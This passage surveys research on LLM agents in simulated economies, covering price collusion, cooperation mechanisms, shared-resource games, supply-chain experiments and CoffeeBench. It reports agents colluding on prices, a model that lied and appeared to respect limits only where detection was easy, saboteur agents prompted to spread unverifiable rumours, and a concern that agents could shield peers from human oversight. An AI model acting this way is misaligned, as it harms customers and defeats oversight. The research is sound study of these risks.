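Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared two forms of enforcement in *Institutional AI*, using language models that compete in a Cournot market. They tested three versions of the market:

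1. The agents had no rules against collusion.
2. The agents' prompts included a written set of principles that prohibited collusion.
3. A public document set out which conduct was allowed, the penalties for violations and how an offender could return to good standing. Software looked for evidence of coordination, applied the penalties and kept a permanent log.

The researchers ran each version 90 times, with six combinations of models. Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs (50%) without rules and 5 runs (5.6%) with penalties. The written prohibition produced no reliable improvement, which suggests that an instruction in an agent's prompt may not be enough to prevent price-fixing.

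It also suggests that prohibiting collusion in the Arena's prompt might not have changed much, though the profit-only prompt is an obvious weakness of that test. But the wording of the prompt did affect the silent sellers that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer studied, and Opus 5.5 refused to collude even though it faced no real penalty, so prohibitions may work better with some models than with others.

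The penalty should depend on how much firms gain by colluding. In the Cournot example, two firms competing in a single market earn 17.8 each a day and could earn 20 each by jointly restricting supply, a gain of 2.2 per firm. If an authority has a 20% chance of catching each day's collusion, a fine of more than 11.1 makes colluding unprofitable on average. If the firms compete on price and would earn nothing without colluding, the gain is 20 and the fine has to exceed 100. An authority that doesn't know how the firms compete could easily set the fine too low.

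Penalties also give agents a reason to hide their coordination. Andon Labs noticed that Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it. The company speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy a behaviour is to detect rather than how much harm it does. If this is right, fines for explicit agreements could push agents towards the silent price-matching that Fable 5 had already considered. A fall in detected collusion would then look like a success even though customers still paid $2 for something that costs $1. Measuring the prices customers pay, as well as the agreements the authority detects, would reveal this.

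## Social dilemmas and the rules that sustain cooperation

Fines can stop sellers from cooperating in ways that harm their customers. Other rules help agents cooperate when the deal harms nobody outside it, as in the swap between A and B. Each player in that swap gets 3 if both ship their goods and 1 if both keep them. If only one ships, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Repetition, reputation, contracts and mediation each change this game so that honest exchange can be the best choice even for a selfish player.

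### How each rule changes the swap

Suppose that after each swap, A and B meet again with probability δ. Both ship until one of them cheats, and after that neither ever ships again. An honest player expects to earn

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who cheats earns 5 in the current round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Honesty is at least as profitable if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. If δ is 0.8, the players meet five times on average, and an honest player expects 15 points while a cheater expects 9.

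The players must not know which round is the last. In the ten-round swap, both players have a reason to cheat in round ten. Since both will keep their goods in that round anyway, neither can be punished for cheating in round nine, and the same argument works back to the first round. A random ending avoids this problem because another round is always possible. Punishment is also easier to carry out than in Welfare Diplomacy, where punishers have to give up welfare to maintain armies. In the swap, a player who expects the other to keep its goods loses nothing by keeping its own.

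Reputation can support cooperation when partners change every round. A cheat then faces mostly strangers, who can punish it only if they know what it did. Suppose the cheat keeps cheating, each later partner hears about it with probability *q*, and the partners who have heard keep their goods. The cheat earns 1 from an informed partner and 5 from an uninformed one, so honesty earns at least as much as cheating only if *q*δ is at least 0.5. With δ at 0.8, at least 62.5% of later partners have to hear about the cheating. Records can also mislead. If an agent's record shows only that it kept its goods last time, a stranger can't tell whether it was cheating or punishing a cheat.

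A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose each player who keeps its goods has to pay 3 to the other. The payoffs, with A's first, become these:

| | B ships | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A ships** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A keeps** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If B ships, A gets 3 by shipping and 2 by keeping. If B keeps, A gets 3 by shipping and 1 by keeping, where the two payments cancel out. Shipping is better in both cases, so A doesn't have to trust B or expect to meet it again. Any payment above 2 would work, since 2 is what a player gains by cheating an honest partner.

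A mediator is a third party that acts for players who delegate their decision to it. Suppose it ships both players' goods if both delegate, but withholds a player's goods if only that player delegates. If A delegates, it gets 3 when B also delegates, 1 when B keeps its goods and 5 when B ships. If A keeps its goods without delegating, it gets 1 when B delegates or keeps its goods, and 5 when B ships. A therefore never does worse by delegating.

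*CoopEval* proves that these rules can work in a much wider class of games. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, each rule can support that outcome with threats that players would want to carry out. For repetition and reputation, δ has to be high enough, and reputation records also have to cover the past partners of a player's partners. But everyone defecting every time remains an equilibrium under all four rules, so agents could have a good rule and still not benefit from it.

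### CoopEval's results

CoopEval tested six model configurations from four developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma and three other games, and each had to maximise its own points.

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, both receive it. Otherwise, the player with the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. A player can earn more by undercutting the other at any price above $2, although both would be better off naming $5 than $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate, but the second player can take 20 and leave the investor with nothing. In the public goods game, three players can each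 contribute one unit to a pool, which grows by half and is split equally. Each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the player who contributed it.

Every combination of models played each game three times. Under repetition and reputation, agents saw the last three rounds, and another round followed with probability 0.8. Under contracts and mediation, each player proposed a design, the players voted, and the software applied the winning design. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earn more gradually replace the others.

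| Rule | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a rule, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and was exploited, earning less than it would have if everyone had defected. All the rules raised the average score, but the margins of error range from about 0.04 to 0.14, so the ranking of contracts, mediation and repetition is uncertain.

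Selection reduced cooperation when there was no rule, because cooperative models earned less and disappeared. With a rule in place, selection led to almost complete cooperation, partly because models that used the rules badly disappeared. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate to a mediator. Because the simulated population reuses results from fixed models, it can't show what would happen if models learned to look for loopholes in a contract.

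Contracts also redistributed payoffs. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored only 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes too nice. A principal choosing an agent would care about this difference even if the group did well.

Because players voted on the proposed contracts, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group, including models that couldn't write a good contract themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did, and in the public goods game 94% did. Most models did worse in the trust game, with success rates between 50% and 67%, though Claude reached 83%.

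### A barter market with saboteurs

A CoopEval game ends after a few decisions, but Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested similar rules in a market that runs for 200 rounds. Its 18 agents all use DeepSeek-V3, and each specialises in one of three goods. An agent loses 1 point for each unit it makes. It gains nothing from consuming its own good, but gains 3 points from each unit of the other two. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods therefore gains 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 points.

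The marketplace has no money, and each agent can trade only with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods without delivering its own. A fifth of all stock spoils at the start of each round. Ng and Shen told the agents that they had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own utility. Programmed cheats entered in rounds 51, 101 and 151, eventually making up 16 of the 34 traders.

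The table shows what an average honest agent gained over the 200 rounds. The agents could exchange messages in every condition.

| Added rule | How it works | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Software makes the exchange if both sides delegate | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputations and can change trading partners | 1,352 |
| Governance | Software fines and then suspends offenders | 1,288 |
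| None | Messages only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Signed terms, with a penalty of 6 for a breach | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a trust score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Court | A complaint costs 1, and a guilty trader pays 5 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can pay 1 to make another lose 3 | 685 |

Ng and Shen expected cooperation to collapse without formal rules, but the market with only messages did fairly well. Gains fell from 318 in the first 50 rounds to 283 in the last 50, when nearly half the traders were cheats. Agents met the same neighbours repeatedly and saw a record of past trades with each partner, and this repetition and private form of reputation may partly explain why cooperation did not collapse. Cheating was also less tempting than in the swap between A and B, since an agent could use the goods it kept only for another trade, and a single leftover unit spoiled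 completely because the software rounded down.

Four of the added rules did worse than messages alone. Ng and Shen suggest that agents left the cost of sanctions to others and that fees deterred them from using the court. This can't be the full explanation, because an unused court should do no harm, yet gains were already 35% lower with the court and 41% lower with sanctions in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had joined. The agents may have punished one another needlessly, or the extra options may have distracted them. The differences could also be due to chance, since each condition was run only once.

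Contracts did best in CoopEval but worse than messages alone in this market. CoopEval's players voted once on a contract, whereas these agents had to propose, review and sign a new one for each trade. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with only messages. Agents also breached 21.3% of the contracts that fell due, although the penalty was twice the value of one unit. Many of these breaches were therefore probably mistakes or committed by the programmed cheats.

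Mediation was free, took one action, and guaranteed that both sides delivered, as if someone held A's and B's parcels until both had arrived. The prompt also called delegation the agent's "strongest tool against defection". Agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades. Mediation's high score is good evidence that agents will use a free and reliable service when advised to, but a real mediator would probably charge a fee and might make mistakes.

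Next, Ng and Shen tried to break the mediated market by replacing the programmed cheats with saboteurs that also ran on DeepSeek-V3. They wrote six versions of the saboteurs' prompt. The most harmful told the saboteurs to mention a real trade and then suggest a motive that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. These saboteurs also made attractive offers that they never intended to honour. Honest agents' gains fell to 1,350, 13.3% less than with the programmed cheats. In the first 50 rounds of the attack, trade between honest agents fell by 28.5%.

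The 13.3% figure is a rough estimate. Each version was run only once, and the first version of the saboteurs accidentally raised honest agents' gains by 14%, so differences of this size may be partly chance. Picking the most harmful of six versions also tends to exaggerate the damage. But the saboteurs may have been weaker than real attackers. Their prompt told them to vote for less protective mediation rules, but the agents voted on the rules in round 1, and the saboteurs apparently arrived only in round 51.

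Ng and Shen conclude that mediation is robust. They define robustness partly by comparison with a market that faces the same attack without the rule, but they don't report a run of such a market. The results from their small society show that a market with mediation survived these particular attacks, and that rules with similar guarantees on paper can have very different drawbacks in practice. They aren't enough to reliably rank rules with similar scores, such as contracts and reputation, or to predict how other models would do.

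### A shared lake

Agents that share a natural resource can't protect themselves from a cheat by refusing to deal with it, as barter agents can, because whatever one agent takes is gone for all the others. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) tests this situation with a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the population collapses.

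The five agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely, since the 50 tons left will grow back to 100. If they take 12 tons each, only 20% more, they empty the lake within three months. After the first month's catch, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. After the second, 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons, so they take everything left.

Piatti and colleagues ran this scenario and two equivalent ones, about a pasture and a polluted river, five times each for a simulated year. GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, sustained the resource in 8 of its 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Most of the models failed in every run. Claude 3 Haiku's agents exhausted the resource in the first month every time, yet scored 91 out of 100 for equality because they had all taken similar amounts.

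Discussion reduced overuse by 21%. When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, survival fell from 53% to 33%, although in some runs the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. Survival improved significantly when agents were asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) extended GovSim by letting agents write laws as short computer programs. The agents vote on each law, and the software enforces those that pass. Each agent needs 7 tons of fish a month to survive. Across eight newer models, groups without laws got through the year with no one starving in 52.5% of runs, even when the lake could supply far more than they needed. With laws, this rose to 75%, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple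 comparisons.

The laws helped much less when the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. Groups survived without starvation in 2.5% of runs with laws and in none without them. Agents often proposed expelling a member, which could have saved the others, but they passed only 1.6% of these proposals when the ballot named the agent to be expelled. Rehm then had models vote repeatedly on one saved law. It passed 8% of the time if the expulsion was immediate and named, and 55% if it would take effect only in a later crisis. Starting the group with a reserve of 100 tons raised survival to 27.5%, usually without any expulsions, though the agents still had to pass a law to share out the reserve.

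All agents in GovSim have equal rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies groups in which one agent is allowed to take everything left in the pool, a setup closer to an economy with a dominant owner.

### Memory and feedback

The repetition rule depends on agents remembering who cheated, but remembering more doesn't necessarily make LLM agents more cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that expanded recall weakens agents' intent to cooperate. In CoopEval, reputation became less effective when agents saw longer records or information about their partners' past partners. A higher chance of further rounds also reduced cooperation under reputation, contrary to the theory. Agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They may have treated any record as a reason for suspicion.

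More recent models show a related pattern. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in two games with hidden rules. Teams of five played each version of a game five times in a row. Team members couldn't communicate, but they carried notes from one trial to the next.

In the first game, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. The researchers measured how widely a team shared this work with

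effective number of cleaners = 1 / Σ *sᵢ*²,

where *sᵢ* is agent *i*'s share of the cleaning. If one agent does 60% and the other four do 10% each, the result is 1 / 0.40 = 2.5. This number fell over the five trials for nearly every model. Several agents wrote in their notes that they could rely on others to clean. In some teams, including GPT-6 Sol's, total cleaning and earnings fell as well.

The second game is an orchard where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Every team stripped it bare before the end of each trial. Claude Opus 5.5's teams made their orchards last much longer than other models' teams did, and they did best in the second trial. From the third trial onwards, nearly all of its agents noted that restraint wasn't worthwhile because the other agents would take the apples anyway. Experience made them less cooperative, but they may have learned an accurate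 lesson about their partners. The study can't isolate the effect of memory because every agent kept notes and each model played only three versions of each game.

When Opus 5.5 played with four other models, it kept cleaning the river and earned far less than in a team of its own copies, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. In the orchard, it soon stopped limiting how many apples it ate. One cooperative agent could keep the river clean by doing more of the work itself, but it couldn't stop four others from eating the apples it left.

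Feedback also affects cooperation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Gemini Pro bid for a network's capacity. Each agent paid its bid and received a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. In one version, two agents each valued the full capacity at 2. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and receives half the capacity, worth 1, for a gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still receives half but gains 0.9.

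Agents that had to consider only the current round moved to the equilibrium. They cooperated when they had ten rounds and a prompt that explained the advantage of low bids and how to punish high ones. In larger groups, they came close to the best joint result only if they could see each agent's bid and not just the total, perhaps because the total doesn't reveal whom to punish. Yao and colleagues call the result optimal for social welfare, but they count only the bidders. The network's revenue drops from 1 to 0.2 and the bidders together gain exactly what the network loses, so for the network's owner this is collusion.

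### Unfamiliar partners

In most of these experiments, agents played with copies of themselves or with a small set of known models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports on a 2024 contest that tested agents with partners and situations they hadn't encountered. All 25 teams had to use Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, and competed by designing the harness around it.

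The scenarios took place entirely in conversation, and a software referee decided what happened. In one, merchants haggled over fruit. In others, workers decided whether to strike, friends with different tastes chose a pub, and village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders. Some tests put copies of an agent in the majority and added a few strangers, to see whether the copies would keep cooperating. Others put the agent into a group of strangers, where it had to recognise their customs and adapt.

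The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible result in each scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent that tried to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The weakness in discouraging antisocial behaviour matters because repetition and reputation sustain cooperation only if agents respond to cheating.

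Several teams said that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so they may have fitted their harnesses too closely to them. The contest used only 14 new scenarios and one small, old model that sometimes produced irrelevant text, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. But the drop in scores from practice to test is a good reason to keep some partners hidden in newer evaluations.

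### Rules, dispositions and enforcement

These rules may replace the ability to cooperate instead of improving it. Under the contract that charges an agent 3 for cheating, a selfish agent and a generous one both ship, so a test with the contract can't distinguish them. If the contract is removed, the selfish agent will start to cheat.

In many trades, if B's goods arrive, A has no reason to care whether B was generous or afraid of the penalty. Relying on good dispositions is also risky because they can be inconsistent. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how often five models helped, comforted or acted to protect other AI agents. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often for models from their own family. Within a single setting, a model's rate could vary by as much as 75 percentage points depending on which model was the recipient.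 Cassel and colleagues also warn that an agent that cares about other agents might shield them from human oversight, though they haven't shown that this happens.

Dispositions matter more when a rule can't cover everything. A contract can require a seller to ship ten boxes but may not be able to specify how carefully to pack them. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang, Tharas and colleagues that when contracts are incomplete, no rule can bring selfish agents all the way to the best joint result, but agents that also value the group's welfare can reach it. Using rules also takes skill, because someone has to write a good contract and the others have to recognise that it is good.

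Somebody also has to enforce the rule. In repeated games, the victim does this. Reputation works only if the record is honest and strangers act on it. A mediator has to be trustworthy enough to hold both players' goods, and a contract needs somebody who can see who shipped and make a player who didn't ship pay. If the enforcer collects the payment of 3 with probability *p*, cheating an honest partner earns 5 − 3*p* on average, which is less than the 3 earned by shipping only if *p* is above two-thirds. With a payment of 10, *p* would only have to be above one-fifth, but a wrongful penalty would do much more harm.

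In CoopEval, the barter market and Rehm's fishery, the software enforces contracts, mediation and laws without error or bias. These experiments test whether agents will use a reliable enforcer, not whether they could create one or keep it impartial. In Welfare Diplomacy, the GPT-4 players had to enforce cooperation themselves, and they failed to punish the attackers.

An enforcer also has to decide which agreements deserve support. The contract that makes A and B ship their goods would work just as well for two shops that want to stop undercutting each other, because the shops face the same payoffs as A and B. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but software that checks only whether both parties signed would collect the payment.

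## Supply chains and other economies that unfold over time

Unlike A and B in their repeated swap, firms start each round with the results of earlier ones. A shop that sells its last crate today has nothing to sell tomorrow, and its next delivery depends on an order it placed a week or two ago. A firm that sells on 30 days' credit can't use the money to pay its own suppliers until the customer pays. A supplier may refuse credit to a buyer that paid late, and customers who find a shop sold out may not come back.

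An agent can therefore make a sensible decision every week and still do badly over the year. It can also cause trouble for firms it never deals with directly.

### How a small rise in demand grows

Suppose a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor each sell 100 crates of beer a week and hold 200 in stock. They all follow the same rule, which is to replace what they sold and keep stock at twice the latest demand. Customers then buy 120 crates instead of 100. If deliveries are instant, the firms place these orders:

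| Firm | Demand it sees | Extra stock it wants | Its order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 120 | 240 − 200 = 40 | 160 |
| Wholesaler | 160 | 320 − 200 = 120 | 280 |
| Distributor | 280 | 560 − 200 = 360 | 640 |

When a firm sees demand of *D* crates, it orders *D* + (2*D* − 200), or 3*D* − 200. The increase over 100 therefore triples at every step, from 20 crates to 60, 180 and 540.

The following week, customers buy 120 crates again. The retailer already had the stock it wanted, so it orders 120 to replace what it sold. The wholesaler ships 120 of its 320 crates, which leaves 200. It now wants 240, so it orders 40. The distributor ships 40 of its 560 crates, which leaves 520. It wants only 80, so it orders nothing. Orders to the factory fall from 640 crates to none, although customers bought the same amount in both weeks.

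This is the bullwhip effect. Each firm mistakes its customer's restocking for a rise in what people drink, so orders grow along the chain even though nobody cheats and keeping two weeks' stock is a reasonable policy. If all three had based their stock on the 120 crates people actually bought, their first orders would have been 160, 200 and 240. Delays make this worse, because a firm that forgets what is already on its way may order the same crates twice.

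### Language models in the Beer Game

The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, gives each of four players one firm in such a chain, from the retailer up to the factory. Each week, the players choose how much to order from the next firm up or, at the factory, how much to produce. Unsold beer and unfilled orders both cost money, and shipments typically take two weeks. The players can't talk, and only the retailer sees customer demand. They all aim to minimize the chain's total cost.

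In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four positions to copies of the same model. Each game lasted 25 weeks, and each model played 30 games under identical conditions.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
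| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The researchers compared the models with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same rules. They report that GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students' and Qwen's were 77% lower. Given the averages in the table, those percentages imply two different student costs, about 5,900 and 6,900, so the size of the advantage is approximate.

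The variation between runs is more troubling than the averages. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, even though the game was the same. To find the source of this variation, Long and colleagues compared how much each firm's order for a given week varied across the 30 runs. Qwen's retailers placed nearly the same orders every time, but the orders from its distributors and factories varied widely, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. The researchers call this "agent bullwhip".

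In the crate example, if chance makes the retailer order one crate more in one run than in another, the wholesaler's orders will differ by three crates and the distributor's by nine, so the variance across runs grows ninefold at each step. Orders diverged across runs even when customers bought exactly four units every week.

A common remedy for erratic answers is to ask a model many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for each order, and neither number reduced the variation. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. The vote would also have to be almost perfectly consistent to work, because a single different order changes the stock that every later order depends on.

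Capping an agent's total spending at twice the total customer demand worked better, cutting average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen, the cap reduced the variation between runs from 26% to 12% of the average. The paper gives Qwen's cost saving as 3% in one place and 22% in another. A real firm would have trouble setting such a cap because it doesn't know total demand in advance.

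Telling every agent the current week's customer demand also reduced costs for all the models tested, by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped the older GPT-4o mini much more, but the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's demand alone.

Reinforcement learning produced the biggest improvement, shown in the last row of the table. One version trained a single model on the experience of all four positions. Another trained a separate model for each position on that firm's own costs, and it performed worse than untrained Qwen. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to system-wide cost information. However, the successful version whose results they report also rewarded each agent for its own later costs. The single model may have done better because it learned from both sides of an order, for example as the wholesaler and as the retailer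 ordering from it.

### Better agents, worse chains

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, by Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), each agent tried to minimise its own cost rather than the chain's. Customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 units per period over 20 periods. The researchers filled the chain with only weaker models (DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1), only stronger ones from the same developer (DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5), or three weaker agents and one stronger one. They ran each combination 32 times.

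Order variance rose by 74% to 82% in the chains that used a single model. Like people in earlier experiments, the agents gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received.

Replacing the wholesaler, the distributor or the manufacturer with a stronger model lowered that agent's own costs but raised the total cost of the chain above its level with only weaker agents. A likely reason is that a firm far from the customers sees only distorted orders, and a clever response to a distorted order can distort the next one further. Upgrading the retailer, who sees real demand, brought moderate gains.

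Letting agents see one another's stock and unfilled orders reduced order variance in every type of chain. With GPT-5 in all positions, average variance fell from 31.4 to 13.7. Total cost was lowest when agents shared information and stronger models filled every position.

Jiang and colleagues describe the agents as self-interested, but each agent's assigned objective was to minimize its own cost, so their behavior is little evidence of the models' dispositions. The result is still a warning for businesses, because a company that upgrades its purchasing agent and sees its costs fall cannot tell from its own accounts whether the savings came at its suppliers' expense.

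### Sharing plans in advance

Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, tried to prevent the bullwhip effect by changing what agents tell one another. In their baseline, agents share each order and the reasoning behind it. Under the protocol, they also share how the order would change if conditions changed. For example, a retailer that orders 120 units could add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and that the current spike looks temporary. Each agent's software combines its neighbours' messages into a few shared numbers, such as a stock target, that guide the next order.

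In a 20-round Beer Game where demand doubled in round 4, the protocol cut total cost by 42%, from $7,300 to $4,251. Orders settled within three or four rounds, compared with more than ten in the baseline. When agents exchanged only numerical sensitivities, total cost was $4,680, so about 86% of the saving didn't require written explanations. All the agents used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, and each setting had only three to five trials. Current models may gain less because they may already handle the baseline game better.

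The protocol assumes that agents are honest and cooperative. This is reasonable in the Beer Game with a shared cost goal, where an agent that misleads its supplier only raises the total it is trying to reduce. Any failure there comes from missing information, poor forecasting or bad arithmetic. A low cost therefore shows that agents can coordinate, but not that they would share the same information with a firm that could profit from it. Suppose the retailer tells its supplier that it would still order 110 of its 120 units if the price rose by 20%. This helps the supplier plan when the two share a goal, but if their goals are separate, the supplier learns that it can raise the price and sell nearly as much.

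Chopra and colleagues also tested the protocol with conflicting interests, in a game where 12 fishing companies share the same waters, much like the lake in GovSim. With the protocol, companies could say that they would keep their fleets small if others did. Over eight seasons, a sustainability index was 25% higher than in the baseline, and it stayed above the critical level two seasons longer. But the fish stock still declined. The researchers also didn't include any company that promised restraint and then sent out more boats.

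### Six coffee firms

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supply chain of two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an LLM agent that tries to maximise its own net income over 90 days. Any firm can message or trade with any other. Sellers post listings, and buyers make offers with a price, quantity and payment date. Accepted offers are binding, but messages are not.

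Every firm starts with $7,000 and a little coffee. Time is also scarce, as each action in the market takes half an hour of a ten-hour day. The rules tie decisions together in several ways:

- **Delay.** Growing beans takes two days, roasting takes one, and so does each delivery. New beans therefore need at least five days to reach a retailer's shelf. A retailer that waits for the spring festival to begin before it asks for more coffee may miss over a third of the two-week rush.
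- **Stock.** Green beans keep for 60 days and roasted beans for 21. Storage is limited, so a firm can't simply fill a warehouse before the festival.
- **Cash.** Buyers normally have 30 days to pay. A firm whose cash falls below zero goes bankrupt, even if its customers owe it more than it needs.
- **Past dealings.** A retailer that keeps a product in stock every day gains regular customers and loses them when it runs out. One farmer is cheaper than the other but often ships late or sends too little, which buyers have to find out for themselves.

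Claude Opus 5.5 dealt with the cash problem by keeping a ledger. On day 14, it noted that it would have only about $550 on the morning of day 19, before its customers' payments arrived, and decided to pay its own bills on the due date and no earlier.

Net income is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, running costs and interest paid, plus interest received. To compare models, Sugiura and colleagues put each one in charge of Roaster A for three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The table gives average incomes in thousands of dollars.

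| Model running Roaster A | Roaster A | Gross margin | Both farmers | Rival roaster | Both retailers | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.9 | 52% | 3.1 | 2.2 | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.4 | 40% | 10.5 | 3.5 | 26.0 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6 | 24% | 10.4 | −0.4 | 35.8 | 51.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.0 | 29% | 5.3 | 0.4 | 27.9 | 38.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.6 | 28% | 5.5 | 3.5 | 22.5 | 35.1 |
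| GLM-5.3 | 2.6 | 23% | 9.7 | 0.9 | 20.1 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.5 | 18% | 12.7 | 0.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.2 | 8% | 8.8 | −1.0 | 21.9 | 29.5 |
| Simple programmed rules | 3.2 | 34% | 4.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| No activity | −2.8 | 0% | 0.7 | 15.7 | 0.9 | 14.6 |

Sonnet and Astra are clearly ahead of the others, but three runs aren't enough to rank them against each other, since Sonnet's income had a standard deviation of $3,500. Three of the eight models earned less than a roaster that followed simple programmed rules. The ranking also depends somewhat on the harness. With a different one, Opus 5.5 averaged $12,200, more than twice its score in the table, though its results varied enormously.

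### Where the leaders' profits came from

Both leaders sold roasted coffee at higher prices than the other models. Astra also had the highest revenue. It wrote a trading script that accepted any offer above a minimum price, paid the bills that were due and listed its remaining stock, all in one command.

Sonnet's advantage was in buying. Its offers for green coffee averaged 15% below the farmers' asking prices, compared with 2% to 9% for the other models. Farmers rejected more of Sonnet's offers, but then lowered their prices. Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram in the end, while the others paid $5 to $7.

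Sugiura and colleagues accordingly describe Sonnet's lead as largely a transfer from the farmers. The comparison with DeepSeek fits this description well, since Sonnet earned over six times as much as DeepSeek did in the same position while the six firms together earned almost the same amount. The comparison with Astra fits less well. The farmers earned $7,400 less in Sonnet's runs than in Astra's, but Sonnet earned only $1,500 more than Astra, and the retailers and the rival roaster also earned less, so total income was lower in Sonnet's market. Sonnet's roaster also had about $10,000 less revenue than Astra's, so it probably sold less coffee.

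A roaster's income is a very poor guide to how its trading partners do. Across the eight models, the correlation between Roaster A's income and the combined income of the other five firms is 0.02, though with so few models the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction. The last row of the table shows that a roaster can earn a lot while the market as a whole does poorly. When Roaster A did nothing, its rival was the only active roaster and earned $15,700, nearly as much as Sonnet did, in a market where all six firms together earned a third as much. A roaster can earn a high income by serving the chain well or by being the only roaster the other firms can use.

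The six incomes also leave out consumers, so the firms' total would rise if retailers charged more for the same amount of coffee. Astra's market may well have been better for everyone than Sonnet's, but showing this would require the prices consumers paid and the quantities they bought. With those figures, one could use the simulation's demand formula to make a reasonable estimate of what consumers gained.

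Sonnet's hard bargaining also depended on having few competitors, because a farmer who refused its offer could turn to only one other roaster. With ten roasters, farmers might ignore the same offers. The leaders' profits also depended on the other agents. In shorter runs, where a much weaker model ran the other five firms, Sonnet earned $7,900 in 30 days instead of $4,300, and Astra earned $7,400 instead of $3,000.

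The sellers in Vending-Bench Arena often discussed prices, but in the main roaster test, none of the models running Roaster A traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message. This changed when the researchers gave both roasters a target.

### Circular trades under performance targets

In real companies, pressure to meet targets is a common cause of accounting fraud. Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that the board required $20,000 of revenue in 30 days and would replace them if they missed it. They also told the roasters that profit was irrelevant and that how to reach the target was entirely up to them. No model had earned that much revenue in a 30-day run without a target. Astra ran Roaster A, and four different models took turns running its rival. Neither roaster was told that the other had a target.

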